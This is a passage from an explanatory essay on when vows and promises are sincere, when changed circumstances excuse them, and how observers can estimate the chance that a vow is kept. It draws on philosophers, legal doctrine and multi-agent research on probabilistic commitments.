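The plan more than doubles her estimated chance of success. Being deeply in love might make much less difference. If 95% of the people who keep the promise were deeply in love when they made it, and so were 90% of those who break it, being in love would raise her chance only from 33% to about 35%. A fact about her distinguishes her from the group only if it is less common among people who fail than among those who succeed, and strong feelings on the day of a vow are common in both groups. D'Cruz and Kalef warn that wishful thinking often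 influences such judgments.

Even 71% may not be enough, since it is close to the 66% that Marušić considers too low for outright belief. To raise the probability from one-third to 95%, she would need evidence 38 times as common among people who keep the promise as among those who break it. Brinkerhoff's answer therefore allows some promises that the group's failure rate seemed to rule out, but probably not Ben's, since he has no special plan and no record of success.

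Marušić finds it disheartening to tell people like Ben not to promise. D'Cruz and Kalef reply that someone who makes a promise invites another person to rely on it, and Clara may suffer if she does. They apply a less strict standard to people who are only deciding what to do, and even believe that such people may sometimes do well not to think about the odds. If they are right, Ben could privately vow to stop smoking on evidence too weak to justify promising it to Clara, because he would not be inviting anyone else to rely on him.

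### Promising without believing

Another answer is that Ben's promise is sincere if he intends to stop, whether or not he believes he will. Davidson's example of the man making carbon copies suggests that people can intend to do something without being confident that they will succeed.

Marušić objects that someone with this combination of attitudes could express them by saying "I will stop, but I probably won't". This is like saying "It's raining, but I don't believe it is", an example of Moore's paradox. He argues that keeping quiet about the doubt would not help, because the attitudes themselves conflict. Ben cannot rationally act as if he will stop and also as if he will probably fail.

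In *Moorean Promises*, Beddor finds nothing odd about a co-author who says that she intends to finish her revisions by Friday but doesn't know whether she will. If she *promises* to finish them by Friday and adds that she doesn't know whether she will, she sounds absurd. Beddor reports that similar promises sound equally bad in Vietnamese, Afrikaans, Serbian, Mandarin and Japanese, so the absurdity isn't peculiar to English. The contrast suggests that Ben can intend to stop while doubting that he will, but that when he promises to stop, he tells Clara more than that he intends to.

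Beddor concludes that people should promise to do something only if they know they will do it. Ben does not know that he will stop, so his promise is defective. He may still have a good reason to make it, because promising gives him an extra incentive to stop.

According to Beddor, Liberman thinks people should not promise if they seriously doubt their own strength of will, but may be able to promise if they only doubt that circumstances will cooperate. This is nearly the opposite of Marušić's position, since he lets people believe against the evidence only about what is up to them. Beddor thinks both kinds of doubt count against promising. For example, if an airline's flights are often late, a passenger should not promise his mother that he will arrive by five. Beddor's view makes sense from the mother's side, because she has to change her plans whatever the cause of the delay.

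### Planning for one's own failure

In 1986 the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter introduced Professor Procrastinate, whom an editor invites to review a book. The best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review on time, and the worst is that he accepts and never writes it. If he declines, the editor can find someone else who would do a reasonable job. He could write the review, but if he accepted, he would keep putting it off. Actualists say he should decline because he would not in fact write the review if he accepted. Possibilists say he should accept because he could accept and then write it.

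In *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, White asks instead what a person should do given what she knows about herself. One approach, which White associates with Jackson's later work, is to calculate expected values using the probabilities of one's own future acts. Suppose accepting the review is worth 10 if Procrastinate writes it and 0 if he doesn't, while declining is worth 6. On this approach, he should accept only if he has more than a 60% chance of writing it. If his chance is 20%, judging by his record, accepting is worth 2, so he should decline. If working alongside a strict colleague would raise his chance to 80%, accepting and working with the colleague is worth 8, so he should do both.

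In Marušić's version of the case, Procrastinate has evidence that he will put the review off, but this is not settled. D'Cruz and Kalef report that Marušić would let him promise if he used this evidence to plan his work and so made it credible that he would finish, even if his total evidence still pointed to failure. They think this standard is too low. If the review never arrived, an editor who had made no other arrangements could fairly blame him for promising it. The importance of the review gives Procrastinate a reason to work hard on it but does not entitle him to invite the editor to rely on him.

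White defends such predictions against the charge of bad faith. He imagines someone who usually says cruel things to her mother on the telephone. On Mother's Day the best thing would be to call and be kind, but she expects she would be cruel, so she sends an email. She accepts that she would be responsible for anything she said on the telephone. She has only recognised that deciding now to be kind cannot settle how she will speak later. Even Levi would allow this prediction of a later choice. White seems right, since she is taking responsibility for a fault by planning around it.

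A person who expects to fail can also use that as an excuse to fail now. White's example is Pierre, whose friend has told him an embarrassing secret and expects him to keep it. Pierre knows he is bad at keeping secrets. He reasons that he will betray her sooner or later, so he may as well do it now, when it would make him popular. Ana could reason the same way about the businessman's bribe. If she thought a judge would make her reveal the official's name next year, she might decide to sell it today.

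Both betrayals could come out ahead in an expected-value calculation, but White thinks neither would be justified. Under his "anti-opportunism constraint", a person who expects to fail at the best course may choose the second-best one, but not for the sake of something the best course would require her to give up. The person who sends the email meets this constraint because she wants to spare her mother's feelings, which calling and being kind would also do. Pierre can't keep the secret without giving up his popularity, and Ana can't protect the official without giving up the bribe, so neither gain can justify a betrayal. But White allows Pierre to tell the secret now if he would otherwise blurt it out later, when it would do his friend more harm.

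White is less sure what to say about Patty, who is trying to stop smoking but keeps an almost full pack of cigarettes because she expects to relapse and would then save about $10. The constraint doesn't forbid this, because saving money doesn't conflict with giving up smoking, but keeping the pack suggests that she isn't taking her decision seriously. A calculation may be enough to explain her mistake. If stopping is worth $5,000 to her, throwing the pack away is worthwhile as long as it raises her chance of success by more than 0.2 percentage points.

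Patty's case also weakens Marušić's objection to promising without believing. If she intends to stop and thinks she may fail, both attitudes give her a reason to throw the cigarettes away.

### How much doubt does sincerity allow?

If a sincere promise requires only an intention to keep it, Ben can be sincere even if he thinks there is an 89% chance that he will smoke again. But Clara would probably feel misled if she later learned that he had expected to fail.

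We could instead require a minimum credence in success, such as 0.95. A person who made 100 promises at that level would expect to break about five. It is hard to justify any particular figure, though. Beddor imagines a lottery in which each participant puts her name in a hat and the one whose name is drawn dies. With 10,000 participants, each would have a 99.99% chance of surviving, but it would still seem wrong for one of them to promise her family that she won't be picked. If so, even a very high credence is not always enough. But the reason she should not make the promise may be that the draw is outside her control, so the example is not decisive.

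Marušić requires outright belief, but does not say exactly what degree of belief that involves. Ben could believe outright that he will stop while still treating a relapse as possible.

Beddor's knowledge requirement is stricter, but he does not think it rules out every chance of failure. On one account of knowledge he mentions, a person knows that she will attend a friend's graduation next May if her belief is justified and true in every situation close enough to the actual one. The remote chance that someone will kidnap her need not prevent her from knowing this. He also considers a stronger rule that would require her to know *with certainty* that she will keep her promise. This comes closest to requiring a credence of zero in failure. But Beddor notes that people often call themselves certain in everyday conversation, and they rarely mean that they give the alternative zero probability.

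So none of these views requires someone who promises sincerely to assign zero probability to failure. Doing so would also remove a good reason to take precautions. If Patty assigned zero probability to a relapse whether or not she kept her cigarettes, she could not think that throwing them away would make her more likely to succeed.

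## What does a vow require once circumstances change?

Few people who say "never" have thought about everything that could happen, though the word sounds as if it covers everything. If Ana names the official next year, we can't tell whether she has broken her promise until we know what happened in between. Ben has almost certainly broken his promise to Clara if he lights a cigarette next year, because it is hard to think of circumstances that would excuse him.

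We can treat a vow as a rule that tells the agent, for each set of circumstances, which acts remain open to her. Let D be the circumstances that Ana's vow covers. Inside D, every act remains open except naming the official. Outside D, she may name him too. Then

P(names him) = P(names him inside D) + P(names him outside D)

Only the part inside D is the probability of a breach. Two observers could agree about what Ana is likely to do and still assign different probabilities to a breach if they disagree about where D ends.

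### Four ways of doing the refused act

Suppose Ana has named the official. Any of these could be the explanation:

- She had promised silence on the condition that his documents were genuine, and they were forgeries.
- He released her by telling her that she could print his name.
- Someone drugged her, and she said the name without knowing what she was saying.
- She broke her vow.

Only the last case is a breach, because a failed condition, a release and an impossibility all lie outside D. These cases would be easy to tell apart if people stated their conditions, but Ana stated none.

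### Conditions that nobody stated

In *De Officiis*, the Roman statesman Cicero imagines a man who leaves his sword with you while sane and demands it back while insane. Cicero thinks it would be wrong to return it.

In another of Cicero's cases, a man gives a patient a remedy for dropsy, swelling caused by excess fluid, on the condition that if it cures him he will never use it again. Years later the disease returns, and the giver refuses to let the patient take the remedy. Cicero thinks the patient may take it anyway, since the refusal is heartless and using the remedy would do the giver no harm. Nobody had stated an exception or released the patient from his promise, and he could have kept it by staying ill. So either the promise never covered a relapse, or he was entitled to break it.

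Cicero seems to think that a person may be entitled to break a vow. He discusses Agamemnon, the legendary Greek king, who vowed to sacrifice to the goddess Diana the most beautiful creature born in his kingdom that year, which turned out to be his daughter Iphigenia. In the English translation, Cicero says Agamemnon should have broken the vow.

Seneca, in *On Benefits*, treats exceptions as part of the promise. He says the wise man begins everything with the clause "If nothing shall occur to the contrary". If Seneca promises to plead a case in court and then learns that it will set a precedent for an attack on his father, he is free to reconsider. He adds that any change in conditions frees him.

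If any change in circumstances cancelled a promise, almost everybody would be free, because something has always changed. Seneca's examples are stricter. If he has promised to go out to supper, he will go in cold weather but not in snow, and he will get up for a betrothal feast with indigestion but not with a fever. He also considers the size of what he promised. If he has promised a gift to someone who turns out to be ungrateful, he will still give it if it is small, to punish himself for speaking rashly, but he will refuse if it is large. The philosopher Zeno kept a promise to lend 500 denarii to a man of doubtful character, but Seneca says that even he would not have lent a larger sum.

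This is close to a model in which the promisor decides how great a burden justifies breaking the promise. Seneca is mostly discussing gifts, though, and someone who expects a gift has usually given nothing for it. The official took a risk by handing over his documents, so Ana has less freedom to decide that staying silent has become too great a burden.

Aquinas uses Seneca's idea to explain why someone who fails to keep a promise need not have lied. In *Lying*, part of his *Summa Theologiae*, he argues that a person who intends to do what he promises is not lying, although he is untrustworthy if he later changes his mind. He has an excuse if what he promised was clearly wrong, or if the people or affairs involved have changed. In the second case he has not been unfaithful either, because he took the appropriate conditions for granted when he promised. Aquinas's example is St Paul, who promised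 to return to Corinth but did not go because he met obstacles.

Sometimes circumstances haven't really changed, and the person overlooked a possibility when making the vow. In New Advent's *Question 88. Vows*, Aquinas discusses Jephthah, who vowed that if he won a battle he would sacrifice whatever first came out of his house to meet him. His daughter came out. Aquinas thinks that a vow can concern something good in itself and still have an evil result, and that the person must not then keep it. He quotes a remark attributed to St Jerome that Jephthah was foolish to make the vow and wicked to keep it. Jephthah already had a daughter when he made the vow, but he didn't consider that his words covered her. Ana may also have overlooked a possibility when she used the word "never".

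Liberman (2020), in *The Mental States First Theory of Promising*, describes a widely accepted alternative to implicit conditions. On this view, a promise creates a pro tanto obligation, a real obligation that a more important one can override. If Ana names the official to save a life, she breaks a promise that still applies, but she is right to break it. Seneca would say that the promise no longer applies, so she does not break it.

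What Ana owes the official afterwards depends on which description is right. If the promise still applied, she probably owes him an explanation, and perhaps help finding a lawyer. Many people would think she owes him these things, which supports the idea of a justified breach. Seneca could reply that she owes them only because the official was relying on her silence. Under Liberman's stricter definition of a vow, which excuses only accident and impossibility, Ana would have broken hers.

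For an observer, the reason a person departed from a vow matters at least as much as whether the act is called a breach. If Ana named the official to save a life, the observer learns very little from that about whether she would sell the name of her next source.

### Release and dispensation

If the official dies, nobody is left who can release Ana from her promise. Liberman notes that many people assume we must still keep promises to the dead. Such a duty is hard to explain on David Owens's theory, because a dead person can no longer decide whether the promisor has to act.

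Private vows have the opposite problem. Thomas Hobbes argued that a person who is bound only to himself is not bound, since he can release himself whenever he likes. If Ben had vowed only to himself to stop smoking, he could release himself as soon as he wanted a cigarette, which is when he would need the vow.

According to the Catholic Treasury Network's summary of Aquinas, if a vow to God turns out to conflict with a greater good, a competent Church authority must decide whether the person who made it should keep it. A decision that removes the obligation is a dispensation, and one that replaces it with another obligation is a commutation.

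In the article reproduced by CCEL, an online library of Christian texts, Aquinas says that a dispensation, or permission not to keep a vow, does not excuse someone who had no apparent reason to break it. If a reason at least raises a doubt, he can rely on the decision of a prelate, a senior member of the clergy. He may not rely on his own judgment, except perhaps when what he vowed is clearly unlawful and he cannot reach the prelate. Aquinas makes a similar allowance for someone whose vow of fasting is undoubtedly a serious burden and who has no superior to ask.

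This arrangement takes the decision away from the person who would benefit from a generous exception. Ana could copy it by agreeing in advance that her editor will decide whether a threat is serious enough to justify naming the official. An observer would then also have to predict the editor's decision.

### Impossibility and hardship

Aquinas holds that a person who can no longer do what he vowed must still do what he can. If a man vows to enter a monastery and the monks turn him away, his duty depends on what he mainly intended. He must try elsewhere if he wanted to live a religious life and chose that monastery only because it suited him, but not if he wanted that monastery in particular. Anyone who becomes unable to keep a vow through his own fault must also do penance.

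Similarly, if someone drugs Ana and she says the official's name, she should still refuse to confirm it the next morning. If she made the vow mainly to keep him out of prison, she should also warn him.

An English court adopted a comparable rule for contracts, now called the doctrine of frustration, in *Taylor v Caldwell* (1863). Caldwell had agreed to let Taylor use a music hall for four concerts, but a fire destroyed the hall before the first one, through no fault of either man. Taylor sued for the money he had spent on preparations. The contract did not mention fire, but the court held that it depended on an implied condition that the hall would still exist, and excused both sides.

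Hardship alone does not frustrate a contract. In *Davis Contractors v Fareham* (1956), a builder had agreed to put up 78 houses in eight months, but labour shortages meant the work took 22. The House of Lords held him to the contract because the job, though slower and more expensive, was still the one he had agreed to do. By this standard, a judge who threatens Ana with jail makes her silence harder but not impossible.

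Treaties follow a slightly different rule. Under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a state can rely on a fundamental change of circumstances to escape a treaty only if the parties did not foresee the change, the original circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. A state cannot use the rule if the treaty fixes a boundary or if the state's own breach caused the change. It must also normally notify the other parties before it acts.

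Courts apply the rule narrowly. Hungary used it to defend its withdrawal from a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia to build dams on the Danube, citing the end of communism, the project's declining profitability and new environmental knowledge. In 1997 the International Court of Justice ruled that these changes were not enough, even taken together.

Ana could make a better case under Article 62 if the official had forged his documents to ruin a rival. She agreed to protect a man who was exposing fraud, and would now be protecting one who was committing it. However, she could not cite a danger she had created by dropping hints about him.

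### When may an agent drop a goal?

Singh's *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality* (1991) explains that in Cohen and Levesque's theory, an agent keeps a persistent goal until she believes either that she has achieved it or that she never will. Cohen and Levesque later let her drop it if her reason for adopting it no longer holds. They also let her intention depend on other beliefs, including beliefs about what someone else intends. Ana might intend to keep silent only as long as she believes the official wants her to, and his consent would then end her commitment.

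These conditions suit goals that an agent can finish, such as catching a flight. Ana's vow is a maintenance commitment, which means she has to keep something true and can't complete the vow on any particular day. A goal of "never" doing something is also too easy to judge impossible. If Ben smokes one cigarette after promising never to smoke again, he can no longer achieve his goal, so he may drop it and finish the packet. Aquinas's rule that people must still do what they can would forbid this. A designer of artificial agents could get the same result by making each day without a cigarette a separate goal.

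Pierre, who expected to betray his friend's secret sooner or later, would also benefit from this condition. Once he believes he will eventually reveal the secret, he may stop trying to keep it, even though only his opinion of himself has changed.

Singh objects that the conditions are too strict in other cases. Joe intends to go to Mars so that history books will mention him, and then learns how unpleasant the training is. He still believes he could go and still wants to be in the books, so under the theory he must keep his goal. We could relax the theory by letting agents drop goals that have become too burdensome. But Singh argues that it would then require only that agents intend something as long as it is useful, and that an agent who checks this at every moment does not need intentions.

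Singh proposes giving each commitment a level, the amount of effort the agent is willing to put in. Ideally, she sets it by how much she expects the result to be worth. She then stops deliberating, and reconsiders only after putting in much more effort than that or running out of reasonably easy and safe things to try. Suppose Ana decides that her silence is worth 30 days in jail. She reconsiders only after the thirtieth day, even though a fresh calculation on a miserable tenth day might have favoured talking. An observer who knew her limit could confidently predict her silence for the first month, but she would not have vowed "never" in the sense that the official understood.

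### Exceptions that leave nothing of the vow

If a vow can have any number of unstated exceptions, Ana can always find one, because some detail will have changed since she made the vow and she can claim it was an implicit condition. D then shrinks to the circumstances in which she keeps silent, so the probability of a breach is zero whatever she does. The official can't use that probability to predict whether she will name him.

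Seneca comes close to accepting this result. He says that nothing happens contrary to the wise man's expectation, because the wise man always allows for obstacles. This may help the wise man stay calm, but it does not help other people predict whether he will keep a promise to come to supper.

One possible reply is that an exception counts only if people could have recognised it in advance. A sensible person who heard Ana's vow could have guessed that it might not apply if someone's life were at stake, but nobody would have guessed the same about her needing a new kitchen. This test gives the vow some predictive content, since observers can work out roughly where D ends before they see what she does.

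Foreseeing an event can also count against an exception. If both parties knew an event was likely and didn't mention it, they probably meant the vow to cover it, which is one reason Article 62 excludes changes the parties foresaw. But people should be able to recognise in advance the general kind of exception, such as a danger to life.

Another possible test is whether the other person would have accepted the exception if the two had discussed it at the start. This prevents the promisor from inventing exceptions that suit only herself, but the other person also has an interest in the answer. The man who supplied the dropsy remedy would have rejected an exception for relapses, and he still refused one when the patient fell ill again, but Cicero did not let that settle the question. We could instead ask what a reasonable person would have accepted. Observers may disagree about what is reasonable,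 but they will agree about many cases. Where they don't, Ana and the official can state the exception openly or choose someone to decide.

### Ana's four circumstances

| Circumstance | If Ana names the official | What people could dispute |
|---|---|---|
| A businessman offers a bribe | She has broken her vow | Very little |
| A court orders her to name him | She has probably broken it | Whether she could validly promise to disobey a court |
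| The official consents | He has released her | Whether he consented freely, and whether she vowed to anyone else |
| Only the name can save a life | An implicit condition has failed | Whether she has instead broken the vow for a good reason |

The bribe fails both tests. The official would never have accepted an exception for money, and nobody would have expected one.

The court order is a harder case. Seneca says that a law or an order from his country excuses him if it prevents him from keeping a promise. But he is thinking of obstacles he did not know about when he promised. Ana knew that courts can question journalists, and the official probably wanted her vow largely for that reason. An exception for court orders would have removed most of the protection he asked for. Someone could still argue that nobody can validly promise to disobey a court, just as Aquinas thought that nobody can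 validly vow to do wrong. If so, the vow never covered a court order, and Ana did not break it by obeying one. Whether this argument is right depends partly on whether the order was just.

The official's consent normally releases Ana from her promise, unless the ministry forced him to give it. A signed statement that his employer dictated would not release Ana if she had good reason to think he still wanted her silence. If she had also vowed to God that she would never name a source, the official could release her only from her promise to him.

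If Ana had asked at the start for an exception when a life is at stake, the official might well have accepted it, even though he could go to prison as a result. But he would probably have wanted to limit it to cases in which the danger was real and she had no other way to prevent it. If Ana named him because of an anonymous threat that she had not tried to check, she would have broken her vow even on Seneca's view, because she had not shown that the circumstances that would excuse her existed.

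## How should an observer estimate whether a vow will be kept?

Ana's editor may have a fair idea of which circumstances her vow covers and still not know whether an excepted circumstance will arise or how firm Ana is. He can estimate each separately and then combine the estimates.

### A zero inside a larger estimate

Suppose the editor thinks there is a 3% chance that Ana's vow will stop binding her during the next year, for example because the official consents or a life is at stake. If that happens, he would expect any journalist, however steadfast, to name the source about half the time. Otherwise the vow binds her, and he expects someone to test it once, with a bribe or a threat of jail. He is 95% confident that Ana is firm, by which he means that she is certain to keep silent whenever the vow binds her. If she is not firm, he thinks there is a 20% chance that she will give way. Then

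P(names him, vow does not bind) = 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.015

P(names him, vow binds) = 0.97 × (0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 0.2) = 0.0097

P(names him) = 0.015 + 0.0097 = 0.0247

The editor estimates that there is about a 2.5% chance that Ana will name the official, but only about a 1% chance that she will break a promise by doing so. If she does name the official, then, she more likely than not has broken no promise.

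The zero in the second line does no harm, because it applies only if Ana is firm and her vow binds her, and the editor is not certain of that. He can keep the zero and respond to new evidence by becoming less sure that it applies. If police search the official's flat, and such a search is again 1,000 times more likely when Ana has named him, the editor's estimate that she has named him rises from 2.5% to about 96%.

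In the same model, the editor's credence that Ana is firm depends heavily on why she named a source. If he learns only that she has named the official, his credence falls from 95% to about 58%. If he then learns that the official had consented, it returns to 95%, because Ana would be equally likely to name the official in that case whether or not she was firm. If he learns instead that she took a bribe, it falls to zero.

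Assigning a probability of zero may be too harsh on someone who gives way once in a long career. The editor could allow even a firm Ana a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving way when tested. This would add less than a hundredth of a percentage point to his estimate of the chance of a breach that year, and after a breach he would still think there was about a 1% chance that she is firm. His other assumptions affect the estimate far more. For example, if he were only 80% confident that she was firm, the chance of a breach would rise from about 1% to about 4%.

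### What kept tests show

Suppose Ana now keeps silent through ten tests. A firm Ana was certain to do so, while an unfirm one had a 0.8¹⁰ chance, or about 11%. By Bayes' rule,

P(firm | ten kept tests) = 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.107) ≈ 0.994

The chance that she gives way at the next test has fallen from 1% to about 0.1%. The chance that she names the official during the following year has fallen much less, from 2.5% to about 1.6%, because nearly all of it now comes from circumstances in which the vow would not bind her. However many tests she passes, the one-year chance can't fall below 1.5% unless the editor changes his mind about those circumstances.

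Ana's silence doesn't test her vow in years when nobody asks her for the name, and easy tests provide little evidence that she is firm. Suppose the editor is 95% confident that Ana is firm, and that an unfirm Ana would have a 1% chance of accepting each of ten small bribes. If Ana refused them all, the editor's confidence would rise only to 95.5%.

The calculation also assumes that an unfirm Ana has a fresh 20% chance of giving way each time. Perhaps the 20% is instead the share of unfirm journalists who would sell a name for €50,000. If Ana refuses €50,000 once, the editor's credence rises to 96%. If she refuses the same offer nine more times, it stays there, because he already knows that her price is higher. He would learn more from a single offer of €500,000. (He would also learn less if an unfirm Ana were keeping silent in order to pass for a firm one.)

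An observer could skip these assumptions and work from the record alone. In *Promises Kept, Promises Broken*, Simari, Broecheler and colleagues score how fully an agent has kept its past promises and use the scores to predict whether it will keep the next one. Their method allows for partial and late fulfilment, so a supplier who promised ten balls and delivers seven on time and three a little later has partly kept his promise. They tested it on US airlines, using earlier years to predict how punctually flights would arrive in 2007, and report highly accurate predictions. Refusals can also be partly fulfilled, since Ana might withhold the official's name but mention that he works in an office of five people.

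However, airlines operate thousands of flights, while Ana has faced only ten tests and failed none. Simple counting gives her a failure rate of zero, but only because the record is short. A traditional correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which makes her chance of failing the next test 1 in 12, or about 8%. The editor estimated 0.1% for the same test. Almost all of the difference comes from his initial belief that Ana was very probably firm, so he needs evidence for that belief, such as how other journalists have behaved in court.

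### Risks that add up

The editor's estimate covers one year, but Ana said "never". A risk that is negligible on one occasion may be large over a lifetime, especially for a vow that someone has to keep every day. Suppose Ben, who promised Clara that he would never smoke again, has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of smoking each day. After 10,000 days, which is a little over 27 years, the chance that he has smoked at least once is

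1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

To bring this down to 1%, his daily risk would have to be about 1 in a million.

In the editor's model, Ana is either firm or not, and if she is firm she passes every test, so his doubt about her doesn't accumulate from test to test in this way. The table compares his model with one in which every journalist has an independent 1% chance of giving way at each test. The table assumes that the vow binds Ana throughout.

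| Number of tests | Chance of a breach if Ana is either firm or unfirm | Chance of a breach if each test carries an independent 1% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 4.5% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 5% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 5% | over 99.9% |

Two observers who agree about the first test can therefore disagree widely about whether she will keep her vow for life. The first column levels off at 5% because that is the chance that she was never firm. The second keeps rising because each test brings a new chance of a bad day or a moment of panic.

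Most people probably lie between the two. Ana, for example, could lose her firmness, and a 2% chance of this each year would become about 45% over 30 years. Risks can also shrink with time. If Ben's chance of smoking starts at 1% a day but falls by a twentieth each day as the craving weakens, the chance that he ever smokes again is only about 18%, however long he lives. An observer can therefore reasonably expect someone to keep a lifelong vow even if the chance of a breach is above zero every day.

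### Promises that state a probability

Researchers in multi-agent planning study how robots and computer programs can coordinate when each makes its own decisions. An agent often has to promise another agent something it cannot guarantee. In *Risk-aware analysis for interpretations of probabilistic achievement and maintenance commitments*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2023) recommend that the agent summarise the conditions on which success depends in a single probability, because the recipient of the promise usually couldn't observe those conditions or predict whether they would hold. The result is a probabilistic commitment, such as an undertaking to open a gate within five minutes with a probability of at least 0.9.

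Earlier researchers treated such numbers mainly as forecasts. Durfee and Singh (2015), in *Commitment Semantics for Sequential Decision Making Under Reward Uncertainty*, also treat them as requirements. (This is Satinder Singh, not the Singh who proposed levels of commitment.) On their account, an agent honours a commitment if it follows a policy that, judged from the moment it made the commitment, would achieve the result with at least the promised probability. A policy is a rule for what to do in every situation that might arise. Whether the result comes about makes no difference, because an agent controls its actions but not all their consequences.

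Durfee and Singh, in *On the Trustworthy Fulfillment of Commitments*, give the example of a robot that can open a gate for a human user by flicking a switch, which works 70% of the time. If it has time for two tries, the chance of success is 1 − 0.3² = 0.91, so it can promise a 0.9 chance. If the first try fails, the chance drops to 0.7, and no plan can restore the 0.9. The robot has done nothing wrong, so its commitment can't require a 0.9 chance at every later moment. If the second try fails too, the gate stays shut, but the robot has still honoured its commitment. Durfee and Singh compare such an agent to a physician who follows proper standards of care but does not cure the patient.

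The promised probability can also allow for a change of mind. In a variant of the example, the switch always works, but there is a 50% chance that a crowd will make it unpleasant to reach. An open gate is worth 3 to the user. The robot gains about 1 by going to the switch when there is no crowd. When there is one, it loses about 5 by going and about 0.8 by turning back. If the robot has promised to open the gate for certain, it must go even when there is a crowd, and the average combined value to robot and user is (1 − 5)/2 + 3 = 1. If it has promised only a 0.5 probability of opening the gate, it can turn back whenever it sees a crowd. The average is then (1 − 0.8)/2 + 1.5 = 1.6, if a 50% chance of an open gate is worth half as much to the user as a certain one.

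The weaker promise is therefore better for the two of them together, but worse for the user. *Efficient Querying for Cooperative Probabilistic Commitments* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2021) proves a general version of this trade-off. When an agent promises to bring something about by a fixed deadline, raising the promised probability never increases that agent's expected gain and never reduces the recipient's.

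An observer needs to adjust the promised probability for the chance that the agent won't honour its commitment. If the user is 95% confident that the robot will honour a promise of 0.9, she can count on a probability of at least 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86. Like the editor's estimate, this figure combines what a faithful agent would do with doubt about whether this agent is faithful.

### Learning what one prefers while staying bound

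An agent may discover after making a commitment that it would rather do something else. Zhang, Singh and Durfee (2017) illustrate this in *Minimizing Maximum Regret in Commitment Constrained Sequential Decision Making* with a problem they call Twin-States. An agent starts in state A, can move between A and state B, and has committed to being in A with probability 1 when time runs out. In each round it takes one of three actions.

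| Action | Reward in A | Reward in B |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the other state | 0 | 0 |
| Stay and take the familiar action | 2 | 3 |
| Stay and take the unfamiliar action | 1, 3 or 5 | 0, 2 or 4 |

The agent does not know the unfamiliar action's reward in either state until it tries the action there. In the method that Zhang and his co-authors propose, an agent with at least seven rounds tries the action in A, then moves to B and tries it there. It then exploits the best action it has found before returning to A.

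Suppose there are seven rounds, and the unfamiliar action turns out to yield 1 in A and 0 in B. After three rounds the agent knows that it can do no better than the familiar action in B, which yields 3. It takes that action three times, then spends the last round returning to A, which yields 0. Its total is 1 + 0 + 0 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 0 = 10. It would have earned 13 by staying in B, so keeping the commitment means giving up 3 in the last round, after learning that it prefers B.

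An agent with the same commitment that knew all the rewards in advance would have gone straight to B, taken the familiar action five times and returned, for a total of 15. The learning agent earns 5 less, which is the most it can lose by not knowing the rewards at the start. With 13 rounds it can still lose at most 5, whereas an agent whose plan ignored what it learned could lose up to 22. A committed agent therefore still has plenty of room to learn. Ana can likewise discover that she would love the life the businessman's money could buy, and use that in choosing her next job, without reopening the question of the official's name.

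In Twin-States, a breach has probability zero. Zhang and colleagues require the agent to meet the promised probability in every environment it thinks it might be in, so nothing it learns about the rewards can release it from the promise. But this depends on moves never failing. If each move had a 1% chance of failing, an agent that had promised to be in A with probability 1 could never visit B, but one that had promised 0.999 could go to B and start back two rounds before the end, because both attempts to return would fail only once in 10,000 times.

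Durfee and Singh find it harder to say what an agent must do when it discovers that its actions don't work as it thought. If Ana finds jail worse than she expected, she can still carry out her original plan. But if she learns that the ministry can read the encrypted file in which she wrote the official's name, her plan no longer protects him, and keeping to it would hardly be faithful. Yet Durfee and Singh think commitments would become meaningless if agents could abandon their plans whenever their beliefs about the world changed, and they leave the problem open. The Twin-States rule helps with possibilities Ana considered when she made her promise, since her plan had to work in all of them, but not with those she overlooked.

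### Why refusals are hard to rely on

A commitment to open a gate is an achievement commitment, because the agent undertakes to bring about something that is not yet true. Ana's refusal is a maintenance commitment, so she only has to keep the official's name secret.

Some maintenance commitments survive a lapse. *Maintenance commitments* (Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith, 2023) gives the example of a gardener who promises to keep a lawn green. He keeps his promise if he restores the lawn after it turns brown, so the paper rejects the older requirement that the condition be true at every moment. That requirement does suit Ana's case, since nobody can make a published name secret again. Ben's promise could be of either kind. Clara might give him only an 11% chance of never smoking another cigarette, but a much better chance of being a non-smoker in ten years.

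Designers of multi-agent systems had found it harder to coordinate agents through maintenance commitments than through achievement commitments, and assumed that maintenance commitments must be harder to keep. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Modeling Probabilistic Commitments for Maintenance Is Inherently Harder than for Achievement*, argue that the difficulty is the recipient's. The two kinds of commitment place almost the same constraint on the agent that makes them:

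Achievement: P(condition holds at time T | it does not hold now) ≥ p

Maintenance: P(condition holds at time T | it holds now) ≥ p

Both formulas assume that the condition can change only once, just as a secret can be revealed only once. Neither specifies when the change might come, so the recipient has to guess. With an achievement commitment, he can safely assume that nothing will happen before time T, because an earlier change can only help him. The matching assumption for a maintenance commitment is that the condition fails at once with probability 1 − p and otherwise lasts until T. This assumption is less cautious, because a failure just before he needs the condition is worse for him than an immediate one.

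The proof uses a walker on a line of positions numbered from 0 to 14. He starts at position 5, has 15 steps, and earns 1 for each step he spends at either end after arriving. If the gate between positions 0 and 1 is always open, he walks left, arrives after five steps and earns 10. If it is always shut, he walks right, arrives after nine steps and earns 6.

First suppose the gate is shut and its keeper promises to open it by step 9. The walker assumes it will not open sooner, so he goes right and earns 6. If the gate opens at step 4, he would have earned 10 by going left, so he has lost 4. Zhang and his co-authors prove that with an achievement commitment he can never lose more than the difference between what he could earn with a gate that is always open and with one that is always shut, provided he is right about what happens after the promised time.

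Now suppose that the gate is open and the keeper promises, with probability 0, that it will still be open at step 7.

1. The walker assumes that the gate will shut immediately, and steps right to position 6.
2. The gate is still open, although he had given this probability zero.
3. On his assumptions, a gate that survives the first step stays open until step 7, so he turns round and walks left.
4. The gate shuts at step 6, when he is at position 1.
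5. The other end is 13 steps away and he has nine steps left, so he earns nothing.

He would have done better if the gate had been shut all along. The example is a little artificial, because a promise with probability 0 is no promise, and a sensible walker would not have trusted the gate at step 3. But Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations with promised probabilities from 0 to 1, comparing several ways of guessing when the change would come. For achievement commitments, the simple cautious assumption was among the best. For maintenance commitments, more elaborate methods, such as looking for the most damaging moment, did better overall in the walking problem, but none was reliable in every case.

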